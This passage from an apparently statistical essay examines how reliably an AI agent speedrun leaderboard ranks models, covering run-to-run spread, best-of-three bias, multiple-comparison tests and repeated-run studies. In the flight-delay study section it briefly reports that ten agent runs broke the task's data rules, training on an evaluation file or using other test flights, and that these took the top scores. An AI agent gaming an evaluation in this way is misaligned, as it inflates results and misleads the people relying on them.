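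| True difference (steps) | Runs per model if σ = 48 | Runs per model if σ = 57 | GPU-hours, day-long runs | Rental, day-long runs | GPU-hours, eight-day runs | Rental, eight-day runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 91 | 128 | 34,944 | $209,000 | 279,552 | $1.7 million |
| 35 | 30 | 42 | 11,520 | $69,000 | 92,160 | $550,000 |
| 55 | 12 | 17 | 4,608 | $28,000 | 36,864 | $220,000 |
| 100 | 4 | 6 | 1,536 | $9,000 | 12,288 | $73,000 |

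The rows for 35 and 55 steps match actual gaps at 24 hours, when Fable 5 was 35 steps ahead of Opus 5 and Opus 5 was 55 ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol Pro. If the true averages differ by those amounts, confirming the order of these top three models would take dozens of runs. The eight-day figures assume that σ is still 48 after eight days, which nobody has measured.

The run counts are slightly too low for an evaluator who must estimate σ from the same runs. Adding one run per model is roughly enough to correct this, and it matters most in the bottom row. There, four runs per model would detect a difference of 100 steps only about 69 percent of the time, so the evaluator needs five.

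Rental prices vary a good deal and change quickly. Hyperbolic's *How Much Does an NVIDIA H200 Cost in 2026?* (2026) lists the company's own price at $3.49 per GPU-hour in July, which would bring a day-long run down to $670. ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices* reports an earlier rise for the same AWS machine, from $34.61 to $39.80 an hour in most regions. Customers reserve these AWS machines for a fixed period and pay in advance, so stopping a hopeless run early does not necessarily save money.

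These figures exclude the cost of the agent's tokens, for which Prime Intellect gives no total. METR set a limit of five days and $10,000 per agent, including GPUs, for its own six-agent speedrun. At that limit, 30 runs of each of two models could cost up to $600,000.

Three runs per model remain affordable, but they can reliably detect only large differences. With σ = 48, they give 80 percent power to detect a true difference of 110 steps if the evaluator knows σ, or about 150 steps if the evaluator must estimate it from the six runs. Since the 24-hour records span only 230 steps, three runs per model could distinguish a model near the top from one near the bottom, but would often fail to separate models with neighbouring records.

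Small studies also exaggerate the differences they detect. Suppose two models truly differ by 35 steps and the evaluator runs each three times, with σ known to be 48. The study detects the difference only about 14 percent of the time. An observed gap must be at least 77 steps to count as a detection, so every detected gap is at least twice the true one. In 19 percent of such studies, the weaker model has the better average.

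Real experiments show similar errors. In the flight-delay study by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, the weaker of two combinations of agent and model came out ahead in 28 to 44 percent of three-run comparisons. Agarwal and colleagues trained each of five game-playing programs 100 times, then drew small sets of these runs to see what a smaller study would have reported. Published comparisons in their field usually use 3 to 10 runs. One program that had looked worse than another in the published results may be better. They also compared a program with a copy whose scores they had raised artificially. Using median scores, they needed 25 runs to establish an improvement of 25 percent and 100 runs to establish one of 10 percent.

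### What reporting the best run does

The analysis so far concerns averages, but Prime Intellect's table lists each entry's best run. Choosing the best of several runs favors lucky results, and for three runs the size of this effect can be calculated from the 54 steps.

Among three scores, the distance from best to worst (the range) is the sum of the other two distances, so all three pairwise distances add up to twice the range. If two runs are on average 54 steps apart, the three distances total 162 on average, and the average range is half of that, 81. When good and bad luck are equally common and equally large, the best run lies on average half the range, or about 40 steps, beyond the model's true average. This agrees with the bell-curve figure of 0.85σ.

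If every model had three runs and the same σ, the bonus would be the same for all of them and would cancel in a comparison. But the bonus grows with the number of runs. At σ = 48, it averages 27 steps for two runs, 41 for three, 56 for five, 68 for eight and 74 for ten. A model with eight runs would beat an equally good model with three by 28 steps on average, which is most of the gap between Fable 5 and Opus 5 at 24 hours. It would have the better record 73 percent of the time, because each of the 11 runs is equally likely to be the best and eight are its own. Readers of the table can't correct for this without knowing the number of runs behind each entry.

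Comparing two models by their best runs favors the more erratic one, even if both have the same number of runs. If two models had the same average but one had σ = 30 and the other σ = 70, the more erratic model's best of three runs would be 34 steps better than the other's on average.

Best scores are also noisier than averages. The best of three runs has a standard deviation of 0.75σ, compared with 0.58σ for their average. The margin on a difference between two best-of-three scores is therefore about 100 steps, instead of 77, even when σ is known. This makes comparing the best of three runs less precise than averaging two runs of each model. By this standard, the 35-step gap between Fable 5 and Opus 5 at 24 hours is weak evidence that either is better. The 170-step gap between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 is well beyond the margin, though an evaluator who picks out striking pairs from a long table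 needs a stricter threshold.

The best score is a reasonable choice when a laboratory can run three attempts and keeps only the best recipe, because it then cares more about the best result than the average. To measure the gain from this policy, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka sampled groups of attempts from their replicates and rejected any that broke the task's rules. They kept the attempt that did best on data the agent could use, then scored it on hidden data. Compared with a single attempt, the typical result improved by 0.76 of a run-to-run standard deviation with three attempts, 1.07 with five and 1.27 with ten. Under a bell curve, the typical gains would be 0.82, 1.13 and 1.50, so the best runs in that study were somewhat less extreme than expected. If the speedrun behaves similarly, the bonus for many runs is a little smaller than calculated above.

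Comparing one model's best score with another's average is harder to defend. Agarwal and colleagues found this problem in published results for two game-playing programs, CURL and DER. CURL's reported scores came from a procedure that took a maximum, while DER's measured performance at the end of training, and CURL appeared better. When the researchers scored DER by CURL's procedure, it came out far ahead of CURL's reported scores, and their own runs also strongly favoured DER.

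### One long run and no measure of spread

Prime Intellect's headline result is the final records, where Fable 5 leads Opus 5 by 194 steps, but each entry's record comes from one continued run. The spread between runs can't be estimated from a single final score, because the formula for the standard deviation divides by the number of runs minus one, which here is zero. Pooling across models doesn't help, because no entry has a second long run.

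The spread between runs was measured at 24 hours and may have grown by the end of the runs. If σ were still 48 steps then, the difference between two single runs would have a standard error of 48·√2, or 68 steps, and a 95 percent margin of 133 steps, well below the lead of 194. But if σ had grown to 70 steps, which is less than one and a half times its 24-hour value, the margin would be as large as the lead.

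σ could plausibly grow or shrink as runs get longer. If luck were independent from day to day and equally large each day, the variances would add and σ would grow with the square root of time. It would reach 82 steps after Opus 5's 2.9 days and 142 after Fable 5's 8.7 days. The standard error of the difference would then be 164 steps, and a lead of 194 would be unremarkable. Runs could also converge. Almost all models found the same winning ideas, so a run that missed one on the first day might find it on the third and catch up. The leading runs would slow down as the easy gains ran out, and the spread would shrink.

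Continuing only the run that leads after 24 hours adds another uncertainty. The best of three has an average bonus of 41 steps at that point, and how much of it remains at the end depends on the correlation between a run's 24-hour score and its final score. If scores follow a bell curve, the average remaining bonus is 0.85 times that correlation times the final σ. The bonus falls to zero if early luck has no bearing on the final record, stays at 41 steps if luck adds up independently each day, and could exceed 41 steps if an early lead lets an agent build on a better program and pull further ahead. Estimating the correlation requires final scores for some of the runs that Prime Intellect stopped.

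Those runs are expensive but affordable for a group that has already paid for 153. Continuing two more runs of Fable 5 from 24 hours to 8.7 days would take about 2,960 GPU-hours, or roughly $17,700 at AWS's price, plus the cost of the tokens. That would give a first estimate of the spread among long runs, but a very rough one, because with three runs the 95 percent interval for σ extends from about half the estimate to more than six times it.

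## From differences between pairs to tiers

The margins calculated so far apply to two models chosen in advance, whereas tiers divide a whole list. Prime Intellect's results page has 17 entries with a record at 24 hours, each a model in a particular harness, which makes 17 · 16/2 = 136 pairs. Drawing a line between tiers implies that the entries above it differ from those below it, and that the line falls in a real gap.

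An evaluator can ask whether any entries on such a list differ, which pairs differ, whether the order is certain, and whether there is a gap between groups. One very good model is enough to show that some entries differ. The order can be certain without a gap, as when scores rise in even steps from the worst model to the best. There can also be a gap when the order within each group is unknown. A claim that models fall into tiers therefore requires a gap but not a complete order, and a gap is hard to establish with three runs per entry.

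### Whether any of the entries differ

Suppose each 24-hour record is the best of three runs and σ is 48 steps for every entry. Each record then has a standard deviation of 36 steps. If all 17 entries were equally good, the best and worst records would still be about 129 steps apart on average. The actual records run from 3,010 to 3,240, a span of 230 steps. A span that wide would occur by chance in less than one in a thousand experiments. With the higher estimate of σ, 57 steps, the expected span is 153 steps and the probability of a 230-step span is still below 2 percent.

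The span uses only the two extreme entries. A calculation with all 17 also shows how much of the spread is luck. The records have a standard deviation of 67 steps, which is a variance of about 4,500. Luck alone would give a variance of 36², or about 1,300. On these figures, luck accounts for 29 percent of the variance (40 percent if σ is 57), and lasting differences between the entries account for the rest. If Prime Intellect repeated the experiment, the new 24-hour records would correlate with the old ones at about 0.6 to 0.7.

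So some entries do differ, and the ranking is informative. But these differences are between combinations of model and harness, and Kimi K3 appears in two entries.

### Which pairs differ

The difference between the records of two equally good entries has a standard deviation of 36 · √2, or 51 steps, so the usual 95 percent margin is 100 steps. Of the 136 pairs, 42 are at least that far apart. But two equally good entries still have a 5 percent chance of differing by that much. If all 17 entries were equally good, about seven pairs would exceed the margin on average, and at least one would in 87 percent of experiments.

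The statistician John Tukey worked on this problem in the early 1950s. *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Multiple Comparisons* (Benjamini and Braun, 2002) repeats his illustration that 250 tests at the 5 percent level yield 12.5 significant results on average when no real effects exist. It also describes his best-known method in this field, now usually called Tukey's range test. No pair of scores can be further apart than the highest and lowest. If the scores of equally good entries would span more than some distance only 5 percent of the time, an evaluator can use that distance as the threshold for every pair, and the chance of even one false claim stays at 5 percent.

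With 17 entries and a known σ, two records must be 4.89 standard deviations of one record apart, or 176 steps, for the pair to pass. Eleven pairs do. Fable 5 beats the last seven entries, starting with GLM 5.2 at 3,200 steps, and Opus 5 beats the last four, starting with Qwen3.8 Max at 3,225. If σ is 57, the threshold rises to 209 steps and only Fable 5's lead over each of the last four entries passes.

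Passing the test is good evidence that two models differ, but failing it is not evidence that they perform equally well. For example, Fable 5 leads Opus 4.8 by 170 steps, and the interval for that difference runs from a 6-step lead for Opus 4.8 to a 346-step lead for Fable 5. Most values in that range would be a large advantage for Fable 5.

Entries with unequal numbers of runs need a modified test. Tukey proposed one for comparing averages and conjectured, without proof, that it would err only on the cautious side. According to Benjamini and Braun, Tony Hayter proved this in 1984. The modified test would suit the speedrun if Prime Intellect compared averages, because Prime Intellect launched "at least three seeds for most runs" and some entries may have had more.

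### Why ties do not form groups

These results can't be turned into tiers by grouping entries that tie, because "not distinguishable" is not transitive: A can tie with B, and B with C, while A beats C. Opus 4.8 is 170 steps behind Fable 5, and GLM 5.2 is another 20 steps behind Opus 4.8. Both gaps count as ties, but the 190 steps between Fable 5 and GLM 5.2 exceed the threshold, so Opus 4.8 ties with two models that can't share a tier.

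Uneven precision can have the same effect. *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods* (Mogstad, Romano and colleagues, 2020) ranks American commuting zones (areas within which people travel to work) by upward mobility, a measure of how far children rise above their parents' income. In its worked example, Trenton scores 0.433, Jordan 0.413 and Albany 0.331. Jordan's standard error is 0.050, so large that Jordan ties with both others. Trenton and Albany have small standard errors and are ten standard errors apart. In an AI evaluation, a model with a single run could similarly tie with models in two distinct groups, making the groups appear linked.

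A common way to report such results is to list every largest set of entries in which no pair differs. The 24-hour records give three sets:

- Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 (10 entries)
- Opus 5 to GPT-5.6 Terra (12 entries)
- GPT-5.6 Sol Pro to Kimi K2.7 (15 entries)

Eight entries belong to all three sets, so an evaluator could call the sets tiers only by assigning those eight arbitrarily. For this test to separate two tiers cleanly, every entry in the upper tier must lead every entry in the lower one by at least 176 steps, but the widest gap between neighbours in the list is 55 steps.

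### How certain the order is

Two entries whose true levels differ by 10 steps would appear in the wrong order in 42 percent of experiments like this one. Ten of the 16 gaps between neighbouring entries are 10 steps or less. By the power calculation used earlier, detecting a 10-step difference between two averages would take about 360 runs of each model.

Confidence sets for ranks express this uncertainty for each entry. Mogstad and colleagues build them from the pairwise results, and *csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) describes software that does so. For each entry, the evaluator counts how many others are significantly better and how many significantly worse. The best possible rank is the number of better entries plus one, and the worst is the total number of entries minus the number of worse ones. No entry is significantly better than Opus 5 and four are significantly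 worse, so its range is 1 to 13. If the pairwise test limits the chance of any error to 5 percent, the evaluator can be at least 95 percent confident that all 17 ranges contain the true ranks.

The table gives these ranges for both estimates of σ. Its last two columns show the groups produced by a method described below.

| Entries | 24-hour records | Possible ranks, σ = 48 | Possible ranks, σ = 57 | Scott–Knott group, σ = 48 | Scott–Knott group, σ = 57 |
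|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3,010 | 1–10 | 1–13 | 1 | 1 |
| Opus 5 | 3,045 | 1–13 | 1–17 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, Sonnet 5, Kimi K3 (both harnesses) | 3,100–3,135 | 1–17 | 1–17 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6 Luna, Opus 4.8 | 3,160–3,180 | 1–17 | 1–17 | 3 | 2 |
| GLM 5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra | 3,200–3,214 | 2–17 | 1–17 | 3 | 2 |
| Qwen3.8 Max, GPT-5.5, Muse Spark 1.1, Kimi K2.7 | 3,225–3,240 | 3–17 | 2–17 | 3 | 2 |

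Even with the lower σ, eight entries could hold any rank from 1 to 17. The ranges are wide partly because they must hold for all 17 entries together. An evaluator who had decided before the experiment to rank only Fable 5 would need to allow for 16 comparisons instead of 136. The threshold would fall to about 145 steps, and Fable 5's range of possible ranks would be 1 to 6. An evaluator who picks Fable 5 because it came first can't claim that narrower range with the same confidence.

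Rank sets can be more informative than this. When Mogstad and colleagues applied them to PISA, the international school tests, they found that only a few countries could be among the top three or the bottom three. Rankings of the 50 most populous commuting zones also held up well, but rankings of counties and smaller neighbourhoods were much less informative. An experiment in Seattle and the surrounding county used a label that closely resembles a tier. It helped poor families move to "high upward-mobility" neighbourhoods, defined as those whose estimated upward mobility was in the top third. Mogstad and colleagues show that a neighbourhood may have received this label through statistical error alone.

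They also warn against the popular shortcut of resampling the data many times, ranking the entries each time and reporting the range of ranks. These ranges are unreliable when some entries are close together. The speedrun list has many near ties, including two entries at 3,160 steps and two at 3,240.

The general method is weak here because its guarantee is for large samples. Bowyer and colleagues' warning about small samples also applies to ranks, since rank sets are only as reliable as the pairwise intervals used to build them. *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* (2025) concerns sets whose guarantee holds at any sample size, but no such guarantee can make up for an unknown σ, and here σ comes from a single published figure.

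A narrower question is which entry is best. Hsu (1981) argues in *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for all Distances from the "Best"* that comparisons with the best are often the ones people care about most. *Constrained Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Multiple Comparisons with the Best* (Hsu, 1984) gives simultaneous confidence intervals for the difference between each treatment and the best of the others. Because these intervals need fewer comparisons, the threshold for the 17 entries falls from 176 to 131 steps.

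Six entries are within 131 steps of Fable 5's record: Fable 5, Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, Sonnet 5 and the two Kimi K3 entries. With 95 percent confidence, the truly best entry is one of these six. Fable 5's interval runs from 96 steps behind its best rival to 166 steps ahead. If σ is 57, the threshold rises to 156 steps, and the group also includes GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5.

The six are candidates for first place, but the calculation does not show that they perform alike. With more runs per entry, the list would shrink, perhaps to one, even though the models had not changed. Membership in the tier therefore depends on how many runs the evaluator could afford as well as on how the models perform.

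### Whether there is a gap

Some methods do produce groups that never overlap. The best known comes from Scott and Knott (1974), in *A Cluster Analysis Method for Grouping Means in the Analysis of Variance*, and plant breeders use it to sort crop varieties. It puts the scores in order and tries every place to cut the list in two. For each cut, it calculates B, the part of the total squared deviation that lies between the two groups, and it keeps the cut with the largest B. It then tests whether that cut is better than chance would allow, using

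λ = π/(2(π − 2)) · B/s²

where s² is the variance of one score due to luck. For k entries, the evaluator compares λ with a chi-squared distribution with k/(π − 2) degrees of freedom. If λ is too large for chance, the method accepts the cut and repeats the procedure inside each group. Otherwise it stops.

For the 24-hour records, with s = 36 steps, the best first cut comes after the sixth entry, where λ is 53, far above the 5 percent threshold of 25. Within the top six, the best cut separates Fable 5 and Opus 5 from the other four. The method accepts this cut too, but λ is 12.2, only just above the threshold of 11.5. It finds no further cuts, which leaves three groups. The top group contains exactly the two models that Prime Intellect singles out.

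This is the strongest statistical support for tiers in the 24-hour data, but it is sensitive to the value of σ. With σ = 57, λ for the second cut drops to 8.6, and Fable 5 and Opus 5 fall back into the same tier as the next four entries. The number of tiers therefore depends on whether Prime Intellect's figure of 54 steps is a mean or a median.

The tiers also do not guarantee that every entry above a cut is better than every entry below it, because the method only limits the chance of splitting a group whose members are all equally good. For example, the first cut falls between Kimi K3 in Kimi Code, at 3,135 steps, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, at 3,160. Two equally good entries would be at least 25 steps apart 62 percent of the time.

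An accepted cut also doesn't show that a gap exists. If 17 models improved in even steps, a cut in the middle would account for 75 percent of the squared deviation. Given enough precision, the method would accept that cut and then keep dividing the pieces. Two real groups of similar size, with as much luck in their results as there is in these records, would give about the same percentage. The best cut in the actual records accounts for 69 percent, which doesn't distinguish real groups from even steps.

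The gaps between neighbouring entries are not decisive evidence of tiers either. The widest, 55 steps between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, is about one standard deviation of a difference between two entries. If there were no tiers and the 17 records came from a single normal distribution with the observed standard deviation of 67 steps, the widest gap would still be 55 steps or more in over a third of such lists. It would usually be near one end, where scores are sparse, as it is here, between second and third place.

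Tukey's test could confirm a 55-step gap only with many more runs. If entries are compared by their average scores instead of their best, the threshold is 4.89 · 48/√n, which falls below 55 steps at 19 runs per entry. That makes 323 day-long runs, or about 62,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $370,000 to rent at the AWS price used earlier. Even then, the test would detect a true gap of exactly 55 steps only about half the time.

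### How far the assumptions matter

All these figures assume that every entry has the same spread, which can't be right at the bottom of the list. If 3,240 steps is the best of three runs and σ is 48, the entry's average is about 3,281, and more than 40 percent of its runs would take more than the baseline of 3,290 steps. But an agent that finds no improvement stays at the baseline, so the weakest entries must have a σ below 48.

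Suppose σ is 20 steps for weak entries and 70 for strong ones. The threshold then falls to 73 steps between two weak entries and rises to 256 between two strong ones. Some differences in the lower half of the list would be real that using a single σ would miss, while the order at the top would be even less certain. Comparisons between strong and weak entries hardly change, because the larger and smaller spreads roughly offset each other. Their threshold is about 188 steps, and ten of the 11 pairs still exceed it. The claim that Fable 5 and Opus 5 beat the weakest entries is therefore fairly robust.

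*Two-Stage Multiple-Comparison Procedures for Steady-State Simulations* develops methods for comparing each system with the best one when the systems' variances are unknown and may differ. To apply them to AI agents, an evaluator would still need replicates of each model to estimate its variance.

The number of runs per entry also matters, because extra attempts improve a best score without improving the model. Prime Intellect continued the "most promising" run, which may not always have been the one with the best record at 24 hours. If it sometimes chose another run, the listed record is worse than the best of three.

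A bell curve is probably the least harmful assumption for these scores. If single runs follow a bell curve, the best of three is only slightly lopsided. Occasional total failures would badly distort an average, but they rarely affect the best of three. If one run in ten fails, all three fail once in a thousand times.

### Prime Intellect's defence of the ranking

The runs that Prime Intellect stopped at 24 hours are replicates, so they would allow a better check than its three comparisons at equal budgets, which all reuse each model's best run. A simple check would be to rank entries by the median of their three scores. The median isn't inflated by picking the best of three, and its standard deviation is 32 steps instead of 36, so Tukey's threshold would fall from 176 to 157. If Fable 5 and Opus 5 also led on their median runs, the evidence that they are better would be considerably stronger.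 Prime Intellect says that its ledger of individual runs is public, so an outsider could do this without any new computing.

The traces are separate evidence, but Prime Intellect already knew the scores when it chose and interpreted its examples. A reader who knows that a run finished first may see the decision to abandon an idea as good judgement, but see the same decision in a poor run as giving up too soon. Having readers rate anonymised traces with the scores removed would avoid this problem.

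Prime Intellect's count of agents that measured the training noise themselves is better evidence, because it covers about 100 runs of 18 models, not just the best runs. These agents are concentrated near the top of the table, which makes it less likely that the leaders' careful habits were accidents of one run. But runs of the same model are not independent observations, and if every run of a model behaves the same way, the 100 runs amount to only 18 observations. Strong and weak models also differ in many other ways.

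Even if the association is real, it doesn't divide the models into groups. The habit, like the scores, could increase steadily from the weakest model to the strongest. Without counts for each model, nobody can tell a steady increase from a jump. Prime Intellect observed that almost every model found the same winning ideas, which fits a difference of degree at least as well as a difference of kind.

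### Fable 5's lead in the final records

The widest gap in the final records is much larger than any in the 24-hour records. Fable 5 finished 194 steps ahead of Opus 5, while the next-widest gap between neighbours in Prime Intellect's table is 55 steps, near the bottom. Fable 5 therefore has the strongest case for a tier of its own.

The margin of 133 steps calculated earlier, for two single runs with σ = 48, does not account for Fable 5 being the top entry of 19 with a final record. Hsu's comparison with the best does, and its threshold is 178 steps. Fable 5's lead of 194 steps exceeds that by only 16. If the spread at the end of the runs were above 52 steps, the lead would not be enough to establish Fable 5 as the best, and luck may well accumulate to more than that over several days.

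Run length also complicates the comparison, because Fable 5 ran for 8.7 days and Opus 5 for 2.9. Two other runs were closer to Fable 5's in length and allow a fairer comparison. GPT-5.6 Sol ran for 6.1 days and finished 316 steps behind Fable 5, and Kimi K3 in Kimi Code ran for 5.1 days and finished 248 behind. These leads would pass the same threshold unless σ exceeded 85 and 67 steps respectively. This is fairly good evidence that Fable 5 makes better use of a long run than those two entries. It is still unclear whether Opus 5 would have kept pace with Fable 5, because it was only 35 steps behind after one day and ran for less than three.

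## Experiments that repeat the same run to measure its spread

The estimates of luck in the speedrun so far rest on one published figure, which is that two runs of the same model typically differ by 54 steps. Other researchers have measured run-to-run spread directly by running the same agent on the same task many times. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran the most repeats, 52 for each combination of model and harness in their main comparison. Cai and colleagues ran fewer but let most of them continue for days.

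### Fifty-two runs of each combination

In the flight-delay study by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, the agent receives a working program that predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late, and it may run 40 experiments to improve it. The score is the finished program's AUC on a million flights the agent never sees. AUC is the probability that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the starting program scores 0.7148.

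The main experiment combined three harnesses (pi, OpenCode and Hermes) with two models (GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash). The 312 runs, done sixteen at a time, all finished within two days, so a run took less than two and a half hours on average. Among runs that followed the task's rules, the typical standard deviation within a combination was 0.0107, which is larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst of the six combinations' averages.

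These data can also be used to check the earlier method of converting 54 steps into a standard deviation. With every run included, two runs of the same combination differed by 0.0147 on average. Dividing by 1.128, as for the speedrun, gives a standard deviation of 0.0130, close to the typical value of 0.0133 measured directly. The method's assumption of a bell curve therefore works well for this task, but it may work less well for the speedrun, where some runs may find no improvement.

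In a further 156 runs, the same three harnesses used GLM-5.3, a larger model from the same family as GLM-5.3 Flash, and scored 0.0091 higher on average. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimated how many runs it would take to detect this difference by putting it into their shortcut formula with the typical spread on the smaller model, 0.0104. The result is 16 · 0.0104²/0.0091², or about 21 runs of each model. The widest gap between two harnesses was 0.0067 on the larger model and 0.0039 on the smaller one. By the same formula, detecting these gaps would take 39 and 113 runs of each harness.

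The run counts are rough because the differences behind them are uncertain. The 95 percent interval for the model upgrade is 0.0066 to 0.0115, which corresponds to 40 runs at the low end and 13 at the high end. The gap of 0.0039 is barely distinguishable from zero even with about 50 runs on each side, so the true run count could be far above 113. This gap is also the widest of three, and picking the widest tends to exaggerate its size.

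A comparison with one run of each model would often have missed the upgrade, since the smaller model came out ahead 28 percent of the time. Three runs did little better at separating harnesses in an earlier experiment by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, which tested six harnesses with six models. For each model, they divided the gap between the best and worst harness averages by the typical gap between a harness's own best and worst runs. If all six harnesses were equally good, this ratio would be about 0.9 by chance. It was between 1.0 and 1.3 for four of the models. It was higher for the other two because one harness used little of its computing budget.

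The gain from the upgrade also depended on the harness. It was 0.0152 in pi, 0.0067 in Hermes and 0.0055 in OpenCode. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had not planned to compare these gains, so the pattern needs a new test. If the pattern holds, a ranking like Prime Intellect's, in which most models run in their own developer's harness, could change with different harnesses.

Ten of the 312 runs broke the rules about data. Five trained on a labelled file meant only for evaluation, and five used the other flights in a batch to help predict each one. The ten include the seven highest scores in the experiment. Leaving them in raises the typical standard deviation from 0.0107 to 0.0133. Since the number of runs needed grows with the square of the standard deviation, every comparison would then need about 55 percent more runs. They would distort a table of best runs even more, because they would take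 first place unless the evaluator checked for violations before ranking.

Some of the spread reflects how much computing a run used. Within a combination, runs that used more processor time tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.55. It is unclear which caused which, since an agent whose search is going well may choose methods that need more computing. The 95 runs that used less than a quarter of their budget all completed 40 experiments, so the number of experiments was a poor measure of effort on this task.

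### The same programs on a later year's flights

The agents chose their best program using flights from 2006, and the flights that determined the score also came from 2006. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka then retrained all 464 working programs and tested them on a million flights from 2007. The average gain over the starting program fell by two thirds, from 0.0280 to 0.0092. Every program that followed the rules had scored at least as well as the starting program on the 2006 flights, but 33 of 446 scored worse on the 2007 flights.

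From the 2006 flights to the 2007 flights, the standard deviation within a combination fell from 0.0107 to 0.0060, but the gap between the best and worst averages fell proportionally more, from 0.0095 to 0.0021. By the shortcut formula, the number of runs of each combination needed to detect that gap therefore rises from about 20 to about 130, and the number needed to detect the model upgrade rises from 21 to 82. A run's scores on the two years were only loosely related, with a rank correlation of 0.38 within a combination.

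An evaluator could therefore make enough runs to establish a difference on one set of data and still see most of it disappear on another. The speedrun has the same weakness, because it tests every recipe on the same validation text and the same eight seeds. We don't know whether Fable 5's recipe would keep its lead on different text or with a larger network. The flight result doesn't show how much of the lead to expect to lose, since Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka did not investigate why the gains shrank.

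### Spread in runs that last for days

Cai and colleagues gave agents 13 research and engineering tasks, using GPT-5.6 Terra for eleven and GPT-5.5 for the other two. The median working time per run ranged from 5 to 107 hours, depending on the task. The table shows the eight tasks whose runs typically took more than a day. Units differ between tasks, but higher is always better. The researchers ran each task only four to eight times, so each standard deviation is uncertain by a quarter or more.

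| Task | Median hours | Average score | Standard deviation | As a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing shapes into a small rectangle | 29 | 88.56 | 4.95 | 6% |
| Training a very small image classifier | 45 | 0.429 | 0.129 | 30% |
| Speeding up a program on a simulated chip | 64 | 120.36 | 9.75 | 8% |
| Programming contest problem AHC014 | 68 | 23.71 | 9.18 | 39% |
| Programming contest problem p150 | 70 | 123.47 | 4.90 | 4% |
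| Programming contest problem p171 | 80 | 84.26 | 13.27 | 16% |
| Breaking a form of encryption | 83 | 155.3 | 2.37 | 2% |
| Finding the best order of 1,000 elements | 107 | 24.60 | 4.45 | 18% |

The length of a run alone doesn't predict the spread in scores. Runs on the encryption task took 83 hours, and their scores agreed closely. Another task, not in the table, asked the agent to locate a source of groundwater pollution. Those runs took about 5 hours, and the standard deviation of their scores was 28 percent of the average score. Such percentages are only a rough way to compare tasks, because each task's scale has its own zero point.

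On p171, the puzzle mentioned earlier, eight runs levelled off at different scores and stayed apart, finishing between 68.3 and 100.0. If speedrun runs also stay apart after the first day, a run that is behind at 24 hours will not catch up merely by continuing, and much of the advantage from picking the best of three runs will survive to the end. But Cai and colleagues set each budget at the point where runs level off, and Fable 5 was still far from that point after a day, since it went on to remove another 284 steps.

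AHC014 resembles the hypothetical example of an agent that chooses between two approaches on its first afternoon. When the researchers mapped the submissions by approach, the two highest-scoring runs fell in one region and all the others in another. Three replicates could easily have included none from the better region.

Starting again often scored higher than continuing. On average over the 13 tasks, the best of four runs with a quarter of the budget each scored 0.54 on a common scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.47 for one run with the full budget. The spread also depends on the harness, so an evaluator can't assume that a model's σ in one harness holds in another. The method *Fork-and-Flush* is named after periodically starts four copies of the agent from the same files with an empty conversation, and continues only the best. It raised the average score to 0.78 and cut the average standard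 deviation from 0.26 to 0.16.

### Spread at the edge of a model's ability

Cai and colleagues attribute the large spread on tasks of intermediate difficulty to runs that make partial progress in different directions. Testing whether the spread peaks at intermediate difficulty requires a task that has adjustable difficulty and is practical to repeat many times, which rules out the 13 long tasks.

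They chose MAX-3-SAT, a standard logic problem made up of many short conditions called clauses. Each clause mentions three variables and holds if at least one of them has its required value. The solver must set every variable to true or false so that as few clauses as possible fail. With random settings, about one clause in eight fails. More variables make the problem harder, and the researchers used between 10 and 100,000.

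They measured success as the fraction of the distance covered between random guessing and WalkSAT, a strong conventional solver:

h = (u_random − u_agent)/(u_random − u_ref)

where each u is a number of failed clauses and u_ref is WalkSAT's result. With 1,000 variables, the formulas have about 6,000 clauses and random guessing fails 750. If WalkSAT failed 50 and a model failed 400, to take invented figures, h would be 350/700, or 0.5.

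Three open-weight Qwen3.5 models, with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, attempted each problem size 8 to 32 times. The standard deviation of h was small when its average was near 0 or 1, and a curve fitted to all the points peaked where the average was 0.497.

Part of this pattern follows from arithmetic. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and average a, their standard deviation can't exceed √(a(1 − a)), which is zero when a is 0 or 1 and highest when a is 0.5. A peak near one half is therefore weak evidence for Cai and colleagues' explanation. The three models also followed roughly the same curve, which is more informative because the arithmetic doesn't require it. The spread on a given problem seems to depend on how well the model does on it, whatever the model's size.

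Two models of different strength can therefore have different spreads on the same task. In the speedrun, the best human record can stand in for WalkSAT. After 24 hours, Kimi K2.7 had covered 7 percent of the distance to that record and Fable 5 had covered 41 percent. Suppose the standard deviation σ is proportional to a(1 − a), a simple curve of the right shape, where a is the fraction of the distance covered. Fable 5's σ would then be about 3.6 times Kimi K2.7's, close to the ratio between the 70 and 20 steps assumed earlier for strong and weak entries. By the end of its run, Fable 5 had covered 82 percent, and its σ would have fallen again. That fall is doubtful, because a model could pass the human record.

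Unequal spreads make three-run comparisons less precise than they appear. If one model has σ = 70 steps and another has σ = 20, the standard error of the difference with three runs of each is √(70²/3 + 20²/3), or 42 steps. An evaluator who assumes equal spreads and estimates a single spread from all six runs would multiply that standard error by 2.78 and get a margin of 117 steps. But nearly all the error comes from the model with σ = 70, and only three runs provide information about its spread. Welch's t-test, which allows for unequal spreads, would use a multiplier of about 3.8, for a margin of about 160 steps.

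In the flight-delay study, the standard deviations of the six combinations range from 0.0096 to 0.0125, about the range that chance would produce with 52 runs each if the true spreads were equal. However, the combinations performed almost equally well, so the hypothesis also predicts almost equal spreads. Testing it on research tasks would require running a strong and a weak model many times each on the same problem.

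### When one idea decides the score

The size of an improvement does not determine how much it varies from run to run. *Automating ML for Science* reports four runs of Claude Opus 4.6 on each of six scientific benchmarks. Each run had eight H200 GPUs for 12 hours. The figures below are percentage improvements over the best published model.

| Benchmark | Four runs | Average | Standard deviation |
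|---|---|---|---|
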